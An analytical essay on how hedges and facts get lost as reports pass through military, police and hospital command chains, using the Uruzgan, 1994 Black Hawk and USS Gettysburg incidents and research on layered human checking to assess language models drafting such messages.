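# How errors travel when language models draft and summarize messages in human command chains

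## Command chains and where language models now sit in them

A command chain is a hierarchy in which reports pass up through several people to someone with authority to decide, and orders pass back down. Armies have the most formal ones, but police forces and hospitals are organized in much the same way. Most people in a command chain never see the events they write about. They rewrite the messages they receive and pass them on, usually shortening reports on the way up and adding detail to orders on the way down.

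Until recently, people wrote all of these versions. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now write some of them. They summarize reports, draft orders and fill in forms, and a person is responsible for reading the result before it goes further. Command chains had mistakes long before this software existed, but the software changes where mistakes enter and how easily a reader spots them. These changes are easier to see after following one message through a chain without a language model.

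### One report and its path

Suppose a patrol is watching a road at dawn. Its corporal radios the company, a unit of about a hundred soldiers. The company reports to a battalion, and the battalion reports to a brigade, whose commander decides what to do. The messages in this fictional case follow.

| Sender and receiver | Message |
|---|---|
| Patrol to company | "05:40. Two pickups stopped at the culvert on the east road. Four or five men. One is carrying something long, possibly a rifle, could be a shovel. Bad light, 800 meters." |
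| Company to battalion | "05:40: two vehicles, five men at east road culvert. One possibly armed." |
| Battalion to brigade | "Armed group of five at east road culvert, possibly laying a bomb." |
| Brigade staff to commander | "Enemy bomb team active on the east road." |

The commander answers with an order to close the east road and clear the culvert. Each level adds detail as the order moves down. Battalion staff decide which company goes, where the roadblocks go and when the engineers arrive. The company turns that into a route, a radio channel and a start time for each platoon. The meaning can also change on the way down. To an engineer, clearing a culvert means checking it for explosives, but an infantry platoon may take it to mean driving off whoever is there.

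The corporal's sighting is the *source*, the first observation or record that the later messages rely on. In another chain, the source might be an intercepted call or a ship's manifest. A *link* is a step where a person, a model or both receive a message and send on a new version. There are three links between the patrol and the commander: the company, the battalion and the brigade staff.

A *distortion* is any change of meaning between the source and a later message. The company left out the bad light and the distance, and changed "four or five" to five. The battalion added the mention of a bomb. "Possibly" and "could be" are *hedges*, words that state how uncertain a claim is. The battalion dropped the hedge about the rifle, and the brigade staff dropped the one about the bomb. A distorted message can still be true. The men may have been laying a bomb or unblocking a drain, and readers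 can't tell from the last line of the table which is more likely.

Two rates describe how well a chain cleans up after itself. Say an inspector compares a month of messages with the patrol logs and finds 20 errors in the reports that reached the battalion. The battalion staff had noticed and corrected 8 of them, a *detection rate* of 40%. Of the 12 that went on, the brigade staff corrected 3, or 25%, and 9 reached the commander. The *survival rate* is the share of errors that pass every remaining link uncorrected and reach the decision-maker, here 9 in 20, or 45%. Multiplying the shares that the two links missed gives the same answer:

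0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate refers to the errors that reach that link, after earlier readers have removed the obvious ones. It also ignores new errors, and a staff officer who corrects three mistakes in a report can add four others.

### Why a hierarchy has to lose information

The staff could have forwarded the corporal's words unchanged if they had only one report to pass on. If a brigade has a hundred patrols, checkpoints and observation posts, each sending four 100-word reports a day, the commander has 40,000 words to read. That would take close to three hours, not counting reports on fuel, casualties or the weather. To fit the 40,000 words on a 500-word page, the staff must drop 79 of every 80.

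*Artificial Organisations* (2026) recounts a general version of this argument from the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon. They held that people have limited attention and memory, so no individual can take in everything relevant to a complex problem. Organizations therefore divide the problem and give each part to someone placed to deal with it. A hierarchy that passed everything to the top would lose the main advantage of this division.

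Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, go further and treat the imbalance as a strength. They argue that in the US Army, plenty of detail should flow up from the field and short statements of intent should flow down, leaving subordinates to work out the rest. They cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. They want AI to condense the information, partly because staff officers now reconcile and reformat spreadsheets by hand, which is slow and introduces its own errors.

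This is a good argument for short messages, but it does not justify dropping "possibly" from the report about the rifle. The battalion had room for that one word. People in a chain have to cut most of the words from the reports they pass on, but they can keep the ones that tell the reader how far to trust the rest.

The battalion's "possibly laying a bomb" is a different kind of change. In *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. Suppose the battalion's intelligence officer knew of two bombs on that road in the past month, combined that with the two trucks stopped at a culvert, and sent up a conclusion. Drawing and reporting such conclusions is a large part of an intelligence officer's job, and a brigade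 that received only raw sightings would be worse off.

The drawback is that the brigade can no longer judge the conclusion for itself or retract it. If the corporal radios at 06:10 that the long object was a shovel, nobody at brigade can see that they sent the bomb team partly because of that object. In practice, the intelligence officer has decided that there is probably a bomb, and the commander has decided only how to respond.

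If an officer wrote the line, brigade can call and ask where it came from, but if a model wrote it and the officer approved it, the officer may not know either.

### The jobs a model does at a link

Models do four fairly distinct jobs in a chain, and the same program often does several of them in one session. Summarizing, which turns one or more long texts into a short one, is the closest to what staffs have always done. The risk lies mainly in what the model leaves out and how firmly it states what it keeps.

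In drafting, by contrast, an officer supplies notes, source papers or a sentence of intent, and the model produces a full report or order. It has to write something for everything the format requires, including matters the officer gave it no information about.

Reformatting, in which a model fits free text to a template, a message standard or a database record, can require judgment. A form with a box for "weapons: yes/no" has no place for the corporal's "could be a shovel", so the person or model filling it in has to choose yes or no.

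The last job is answering questions about source material. A user uploads files and asks, for example, whether any of the men were armed. Many systems do this by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds passages that seem relevant and the model then writes an answer from them. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's in-house AI platform, offers this for users' own documents. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also began moving its policy search tool, GAMECHANGER, onto the platform, as CDAO (2026) announced. The answer may never circulate as a document, because the user includes it in their next message, where later readers have no sign that a model supplied it.

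A person at each link still chooses the material and sends the result on under their own name. This distinguishes these chains from pipelines in which models pass text directly to other models, and from image-recognition systems such as the detection software in Maven, a US targeting system. Matei and Reed report that Maven cut the processing of satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. If a detector mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the error occurs at the source, before anyone has written a message.

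### How widespread this is in late 2026

The best-documented adopter is the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) orders it to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects" across warfighting, intelligence and office work. One, GenAI.mil, is to make leading commercial models available to three million military and civilian staff at every classification level. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

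The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set in law. It directs officials to track deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and to set benchmarks for whether models answer objectively, but the unclassified text does not direct anyone to count the errors in what the tools write.

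GenAI.mil had opened a month earlier with a version of Google's Gemini, which CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) described as the first of several models. The department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI system. The official user count rose from a million in February (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) to over 1.6 million in late June (the CDAO announcement) and 1.7 million by the start of September (Fortune, 2026).

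It is harder to say how much these people use it. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told the audience at Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026) that 1.5 million were using AI every day. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

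Mazol's version fits the usage data better. CDO Magazine's figures for May, 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, come to about 44 prompts each since December, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within two days of Mazol's remarks, gives a top official's still larger number. That number is consistent with 1.7 million only if the two officials were counting different things or use had jumped almost overnight. Half a million regular users, about one in six of the workforce, seems the safest figure.

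Much of what the models do is paperwork, and some of it travels up a chain. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress. An employee loads in the papers, and the model drafts in five hours what would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The potential volume is large. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites official figures showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

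There is little evidence on quality. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), another official, Jacob Glassman, recalls telling a short-staffed team to use the platform for a report to Congress. About a week later, the team called the result its best in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work. Some of the 195 hours in Michael's example presumably went on typing and layout, but some must have gone on reading the papers, which is when a person would notice that a draft had got them wrong.

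When asked about models that make things up, Michael pointed to written policies and an hour-long training course. He said 50,000 people had signed up for the course, about one in thirty of the users he claimed. He also compared the rules to those for a web browser. The comparison doesn't suit reports very well because a model, unlike a browser displaying someone else's page, writes new text that goes out under the employee's name.

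Michael stressed that he was talking about "the average employee" and not about forces in combat, but that distinction is becoming less clear. He said that wartime orders take several weeks and a great deal of paper, and that the department wants to produce them in an hour. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said every combatant command now has access to AI, although people still draw up target lists without it. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team already streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Mazol said that frontier models would also spread to the secret and top-secret networks. User counts are available for office work, though they disagree, while the information on operational reports and orders is mostly plans and the names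 of units.

Police forces started on a narrower task. In 2024 Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras, launched Draft One. It transcribes the sound from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into the narrative section of the incident report. The officer edits and signs the text, which then goes to a supervisor and perhaps a prosecutor. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so there is no single head count to compare with the Pentagon's.

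The hospital equivalent is the "ambient scribe", software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced in 2024 that it would offer one to doctors across its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Nurses, specialists and the next shift work from the signed note, and few of them were present at the consultation.

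## How reports went wrong in chains with no language model

To judge how a language model affects a command chain, one needs to know how the chain performs when people write everything. Routine reports provide little evidence because people rarely check them against the source afterward. Fatal accidents are better documented because investigators collect the logs and recordings, interview people at every link, and can often work out who knew what at which minute.

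Accidents are also a skewed sample. Nobody holds an inquiry when a report was mistaken and a skeptical officer was right to play it down, so the three American cases below can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They do show in detail how messages changed, or failed to move, from one person to the next.

### Uruzgan, 2010: how "two children" became "two possible children"

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. To the north, a Predator drone was filming three moving vehicles. The people inside were civilians, including students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and parents taking children to see relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. A few hours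 later, American helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

Nobody at Khod could see the vehicles. At an air base in Florida, video analysts called screeners watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat room, which the drone's crew read in Nevada. The pilot radioed what he thought important to an air controller at Khod, who worked beside the ground force commander, the officer with authority to order a strike. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs these exchanges from the record of Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale's official investigation.

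| Time | Screeners to drone crew | Pilot to air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A man in the truck has "a possible weapon" | "Possible weapon", then "possible rifle" |
| 05:36 | "At least one child" near the SUV | Nothing yet |
| 05:38 | "Two children" at the red SUV | "Two possible children in the SUV" |
| From 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are "too far away" to be flanking | Nothing |
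| After 07:30 | A count of the passengers | "21 MAMs, no females, two possible children" |
| Soon after | A corrected count | "Only one adolescent" |

The crew did not believe the screeners' reports of children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour and would say at most "maybe a teenager". The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but so slow to report a rifle, and why they hadn't said "possible child". About a minute later, he told McHale that when the crew were unsure of a screener's call, they passed it on as a "possible".

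The screeners' exact words are in some doubt. The messages in the record are those a senior sergeant read aloud to McHale from a printout. The sergeant later maintained that everything had been called "possible" before the strike, but none of the messages he had read out about children contained the word.

When the pilot added "possible", he accurately reported his own belief, since he had not seen a child, but the controller could not tell whose doubt it was. The screeners, whose job was to read the video, had stated flatly that there were children, and it was the crew who doubted it. In the same transmission the pilot reported a "possible rifle", and the screeners really had been tentative about that. So the controller heard about a rifle and two children at the same level of certainty, when the screeners were unsure of the rifle but sure of the children. "Screeners see two children, we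 can't confirm" would have taken hardly any longer to say and would have kept both the claim and the doubt. A readback, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it, would only have confirmed the word "possible".

The children's reported age also rose as the report was passed along. When the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew answered "early teens" without asking the screeners, who agreed afterwards and then reduced the number of children to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, and by then the children were considered, if at all, as possible fighters.

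Claims about the threat, by contrast, grew stronger as they were passed along. Just after 05:30 the controller was still saying that the team needed "PID", or positive identification, before aircraft could attack. At 05:36 the team's headquarters in Kandahar logged the commander's report of PID on 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". Two minutes earlier the screeners had been reporting one possible weapon. A gunship had also been watching the convoy, so the commander may have had other sightings to go on, but the log entry contains no hedge.

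At 05:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into the back of the SUV. The drone crew then saw what they thought was a scuffle in the pickup, and the pilot radioed that they had witnessed the "potential use of human shields". This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. The controller received a hedged conclusion, but not the few seconds of blurry movement it was based on.

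A few minutes later, a precautionary request for helicopters became a report of combat. The commander had declared an "AirTIC", an unofficial term Special Forces had coined for when they expected a fight and wanted aircraft nearby. A TIC, for "troops in contact", means that soldiers are exchanging fire with an enemy. The duty officer who authorized the launch logged a TIC, and the helicopter crews took off believing that dozens of Taliban were closing in on a small team. The colonel commanding the special operations task force at Bagram also recalled his staff waking him with news of a TIC.

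Around 06:50 two jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west. The controller wondered aloud whether they were trying to outflank the team or avoid it. The lead screener, who had been plotting their route on a map, typed that they were leaving, then that they were too far away to be flanking. The drone crew's intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and nobody radioed the screener's view to Khod. The pilot told McHale that treating the convoy as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers safe. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean holding fire. The pilot was worried about leaving the soldiers unprotected, while the officer was worried about firing by mistake. What the commander heard was based on the pilot's interpretation.

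The Kandahar headquarters came closer to stopping the strike than anyone else in the chain. Its lawyer asked how far the convoy was from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometers. The lawyer advised that there were no grounds for a strike, and the staff agreed to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles instead. The commander at Khod didn't know this. His satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries, so to reach him the staff would have had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, who would have radioed the controller, who would have told the commander to switch on his phone. The commander thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while a helicopter pilot estimated about three hours.

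The colonel at Bagram, who pressed Kandahar for a strike, believed throughout that the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. He had the drone video on his wall and had not looked at a map. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometers from Khod when the drone crew first saw them and 15 kilometers away when the helicopters hit them.

McHale concluded that the commander lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were and which way they were going. According to the text U.S. Forces Afghanistan published, drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force, and poorly functioning command posts failed to give the commander the analysis he needed. McHale also wanted the military to stop using "MAM" (military-age male), which he thought implied that every adult man was a combatant. Gen. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO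 force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more junior ones.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, McHale found that the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That is hard to reconcile with the radio traffic, in which "two possible children" did reach the controller beside him. A statement from the US Air Force (2010) cited communication failures by ground units as well as air units, which fits the traffic better. The screeners also made errors. They counted 21 men and no women, but the vehicles held more than 30 people, including some women. If every word they typed had been forwarded to the commander, he would have learned about the children but still been misled about the number of people and the presence of women.

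### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

Sixteen years before the weakened warning in Uruzgan, the people in northern Iraq who had the vital fact never sent it. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds, killing all 26 people on board. An Air Force board investigated, and *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, later went over the board's evidence and drew on interviews with more than 160 people.

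The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that directed the other aircraft, knew that the helicopters had taken off and were flying east into the zone, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots had orders to search the zone before anyone else entered it, so by the rules no friendly aircraft should have been there. The daily flight schedule did not give the helicopters' times, and commanders corrected this within a day of the shootdown.

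The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had unidentified aircraft on radar. The crew had electronic data showing friendly aircraft in that area and were responsible for identifying unknowns, but they did not mention the helicopters. A pilot who hears nothing about friendly aircraft after such a report can easily assume there are none nearby. The helicopter crews could not correct the pilots because they were on a different radio frequency and heard none of the conversation.

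The F-15 pilots also queried the helicopters electronically for a coded identification reply, but got nothing they could rely on. So each pilot flew past once to look. The board judged that they passed too fast, too high and too far away to make out the markings. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings where an Iraqi Hind helicopter carries weapons, and the lead pilot took them for Hinds. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

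The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, could also have intervened. He had the authority to call off an attack, and standing orders required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to him, but they never did. About a week earlier, the director of operations had repeated this rule aloud after F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. A board representative told GAO that making the call "may not have been common practice". The organizational scholar Scott Snook later named this kind of departure from the rules practical drift.

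The board's account also contained distortions. It quoted a commander who said that the command element could not have stopped the attack, although better-placed witnesses had testified that it could. The board's president blamed the missing electronic reply on the helicopters' use of the wrong code. A later Air Force analysis could not explain the missing reply, but found that in some of the modes the pilots said they used, their equipment should have received a reply regardless of the code. An inquiry is itself a chain of people summarizing other people's evidence, and GAO caught these errors only by going back to the testimony.

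### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the USS *Gettysburg*, information about the ship's own equipment went missing. Just before midnight Greenwich time on December 21, 2024, the cruiser fired two missiles at American jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The *Gettysburg* crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier group.

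The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing on and off. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that sailors had noticed the faults but did not properly report them up the chain. As the jets were returning, the watch changed in the combat information center, where the crew tracks and engages targets. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know about the fault. To them the jets were "unknown", although investigators found several other pieces of data that should have identified the jets as friendly.

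A note that the identification system was unreliable would have hedged every label the system produced, just as the corporal's "bad light, 800 meters" served as a hedge in the fictional patrol report. Without such a note, "unknown" could mean either that an aircraft had failed to identify itself or that the ship had failed to recognize it. The first is a reason for suspicion, but the operator learns nothing about the aircraft from the second.

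Other gaps made the suspicious reading more likely. Nobody from the *Gettysburg* had taken part in planning that night's air strikes, and many of the watch did not know when or how the jets would return. Planners had not circulated the air defense briefing to every unit. Some radio messages from the returning jets went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Equipment clearly mattered too. The Aviationist lists faults in the ship's identification system and in a radar plane overhead, although the same article says that no mechanical failure contributed. A Navy official told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system.

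The warnings came almost at the moment of firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had labeled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side, yet the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* launched nothing more in that time, so the delay did no further damage, but the ship had also been tracking a third American jet as a target.

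Investigators gave most of the blame to the cruiser's captain. They also found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). These people failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists this failure among the causes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that sailors relied too heavily on information from the ship's systems. The inquiry also held that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to ask, because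 the launches were about a minute apart and the admiral first had to learn that the earlier shot was a mistake.

### Experiments with human relays

An inquiry traces one message through one chain, but psychologists have passed the same message through many people to see which changes recur. Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, described the classic method, serial reproduction, in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a short text twice, waited at least a quarter of an hour and wrote it down from memory. The next person did the same with that version. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings. Strange events became ordinary or dropped out, and conclusions were sometimes reversed. Bartlett also noticed that people could be quite satisfied with their versions and believe they had left out only minor details.

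Bartlett's volunteers worked from memory, which most people in a command chain don't have to do. The Predator pilot had the screeners' words on a screen beside him when he changed them, so forgetting can't fully explain how reports go wrong.

In *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems* (1958), the American psychologist Donald Campbell reviewed laboratory findings on how people distort the messages they pass on. People shorten messages, tend to lose the middle, and sharpen contrasts. They also bend a message toward earlier ones they have received, their own attitudes, and what they think the receiver wants to hear. These errors lean in a predictable direction, like those of an instrument that reads a little high, so a second reader with the same expectations will not cancel them out. The drone crew, for example, had already heard that the Taliban were massing.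 When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, as many Afghans would, the camera operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) passed information about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial chemical through chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with different content. Judgments of how dangerous the chemical was were passed on more accurately than the facts, because people reshaped the message to suit what they already thought. If the same happened in a command chain, the person at the top would get a clear sense of threat but little of the evidence for it.

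People also hold some messages back. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students relay a message telling someone to phone home. The students were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad, even though they had not caused the news and had no career at stake. William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) surveyed 52 pairs of managers and their bosses in three companies, where careers were at stake. The managers who most wanted promotion gave their bosses the least accurate picture of their problems, especially if they did not trust those bosses. This was a survey, so ambition may not have been the cause, but Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found similar filtering under controlled conditions in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974). Their participants passed favorable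 information upward more readily than unfavorable information, and low trust made the filtering worse.

The accident records contain some likely examples. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the Uruzgan strike, two command posts waited 12 hours to report probable civilian casualties, which the rules required them to report immediately. The silence about the *Gettysburg*'s identification system is harder to interpret, because sailors may have feared looking incompetent or may just have grown used to a fault that came and went.

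### What the cases share

In each case, before anyone fired, somebody in the chain had information that could have prevented the shooting. The people watching the targets also expected an enemy and took missing information as a sign of one. The F-15 pilots got no usable electronic reply and concluded that the helicopters were Iraqi. The Predator crew saw few weapons and assumed that the passengers had hidden them.

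The remedy depends on what happened to the missing information, which differed from case to case. The word "children" went from Florida to Nevada intact and changed there, nearly three hours before the commander decided to attack. A copy of the chat log at Khod would have shown him what the screeners had written. A copy would not have helped the F-15 pilots, because the AWACS crew never sent a message. On the *Gettysburg*, sailors had weeks to report the identification fault but about a minute to stop the second missile.

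A language model that summarizes or drafts messages could have made the outcome in Uruzgan better or worse, because the trouble there came largely from how people reworded what they had received. It would have had much less effect over Iraq, because without access to the AWACS crew's data it could not have passed on a fact that nobody had put into a message.

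## Why several layers of checking can still let an error through

In all three American cases, several people had a chance to stop the mistake. Adding checkers helps less in practice than it would if they worked independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if one inspector spots a fault 70% of the time, a second, equally skilled inspector working independently raises the chance that at least one of them spots it to 91%, and a third raises it to 97.3%. But Cymek adds that people who repeat each other's checks are rarely independent. Accident researchers have offered several explanations for why real checks fall short of these figures, and some have looked for organizations where extra checks work.

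### Holes in the layers

The best-known picture of layered checking comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Each slice, such as an alarm, a procedure or a watchful person, stops most dangers but has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually gets through only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

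Reason attributed the holes to two causes. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the danger, and their effects usually pass quickly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers or procedure writers built in earlier, and they can remain harmless for years. On the *Gettysburg*, firing on the jets was an active failure, while the planners' failure to send the air defense briefing to every unit was a latent condition. Reason thought organizations should target latent conditions because these can be found before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

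In a message chain, a latent condition can be as ordinary as a form with a yes/no box for weapons, which removes the corporal's "possibly" no matter who fills it in. The term "AirTIC" in Uruzgan was another latent condition, because it was easily logged as a TIC.

The Swiss cheese model is easy to misread as saying that layers of checking fail independently. Perneger's *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes the holes in the layers as opening and closing at random. If they did, multiplying the layers' miss rates would give the chance of an error getting through all of them. But Reason also wrote that mishaps are far from random, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If that is right, a second reader in the same circumstances as the first is likely to miss the same errors.

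Holes can also appear without anyone deciding anything, as in the practical drift that Snook saw in the Black Hawk case. The publisher's blurb for his book, on Schweitzer Online, calls it "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People write procedures for the rare day when every unit depends on every other. On ordinary days, each unit finds that a shorter way works and drops the steps it doesn't seem to need. This becomes dangerous when the rare day arrives and each unit assumes that the others still follow the procedures.

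Suppose a battalion requires an officer to compare every summary with the original reports. On a busy night the officer skips the comparison, and nothing goes wrong. A few months later nobody does it, but brigade still trusts the summaries because it believes someone has checked them. An inspector who counted the layers in the rulebook would include a check that no longer happens.

### How long people have to correct a mistake

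In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces his theory to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures coincided there. Operators could have handled any one alone, and three had happened before. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow called accidents like this "normal" because certain systems inevitably produce them, however rarely. In these systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that their parts depend on each other so closely, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before people can contain it. *Normal Accidents*, a summary on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, explains tight coupling in terms of time. Once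 a process starts, it has to finish within a certain period. Perrow's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where a dean who makes a bad decision can usually delay or retract it.

The same chain of people can be loosely coupled for one message and tightly coupled for another. If a clerk finds a wrong figure in a report to Congress a week after it went out, the department can still send a correction. On the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, the second missile followed the first by about a minute. Anything that shortens the time between a report and the response to it tightens the coupling, even if every reader is as careful as before.

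Perrow also described a dilemma that he could not resolve without massive redesign. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only people close to the work can make sense of small, odd failures. In Uruzgan, the people who knew about the children and the distance were in Florida and Kandahar, while the commander with authority to order a strike was at Khod.

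### Checkers who rely on one another

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the plants less secure. His three reasons apply equally to people who check messages.

Sagan's first reason is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats every layer at once. Don Norman, a design researcher, illustrates it in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) with the DC-10 airliner. The plane had three separate hydraulic systems so that pilots could still steer if one failed, but debris from a single engine could cut all three. Likewise, one faulty summary can mislead all five officers who read it. The second reason is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because the others are there.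 Leveson, Allen and Storey recount in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the wingman over Iraq was supposed to provide a second check, but he never confirmed the identification and the attack went ahead. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel well protected. A commander may act faster on a report that has passed five desks than on a raw sighting, even if nobody at those desks checked it.

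How much these effects matter depends on their size, which Sagan did not know. To illustrate shirking, he assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, but adding more lowers the total, and a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004) changed one assumption in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, published in the same journal issue. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the total climbs to about 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. With a 5% cut, it rises to almost 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size.

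Bunn also noted that extra colleagues can make people try harder. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. He wanted data from mock attacks to settle the question. A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

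Psychologists have since measured shirking in the laboratory, usually under the name social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of watching an automated system and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, pairs did no better than one person. When the researchers led people to expect feedback on their own performance, the loafing largely disappeared and pairs did better than people working alone.

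In the experiment closest to a message chain, which Cymek reviews, people checked a document for errors one after another. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. A reader who has learned that the battalion's reports are usually right has a sensible reason to spend less time on the next one, but may then miss a mistake in it.

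In her own two experiments, Cymek had people search images for a rare target letter. In the first, pair members did not see each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected from two independent searchers. In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped appearing, although nine more targets followed. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but they found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, about the same as people working alone (3.2). Pairs together found about six, so adding a second inspector helped considerably even though that inspector worked faster.

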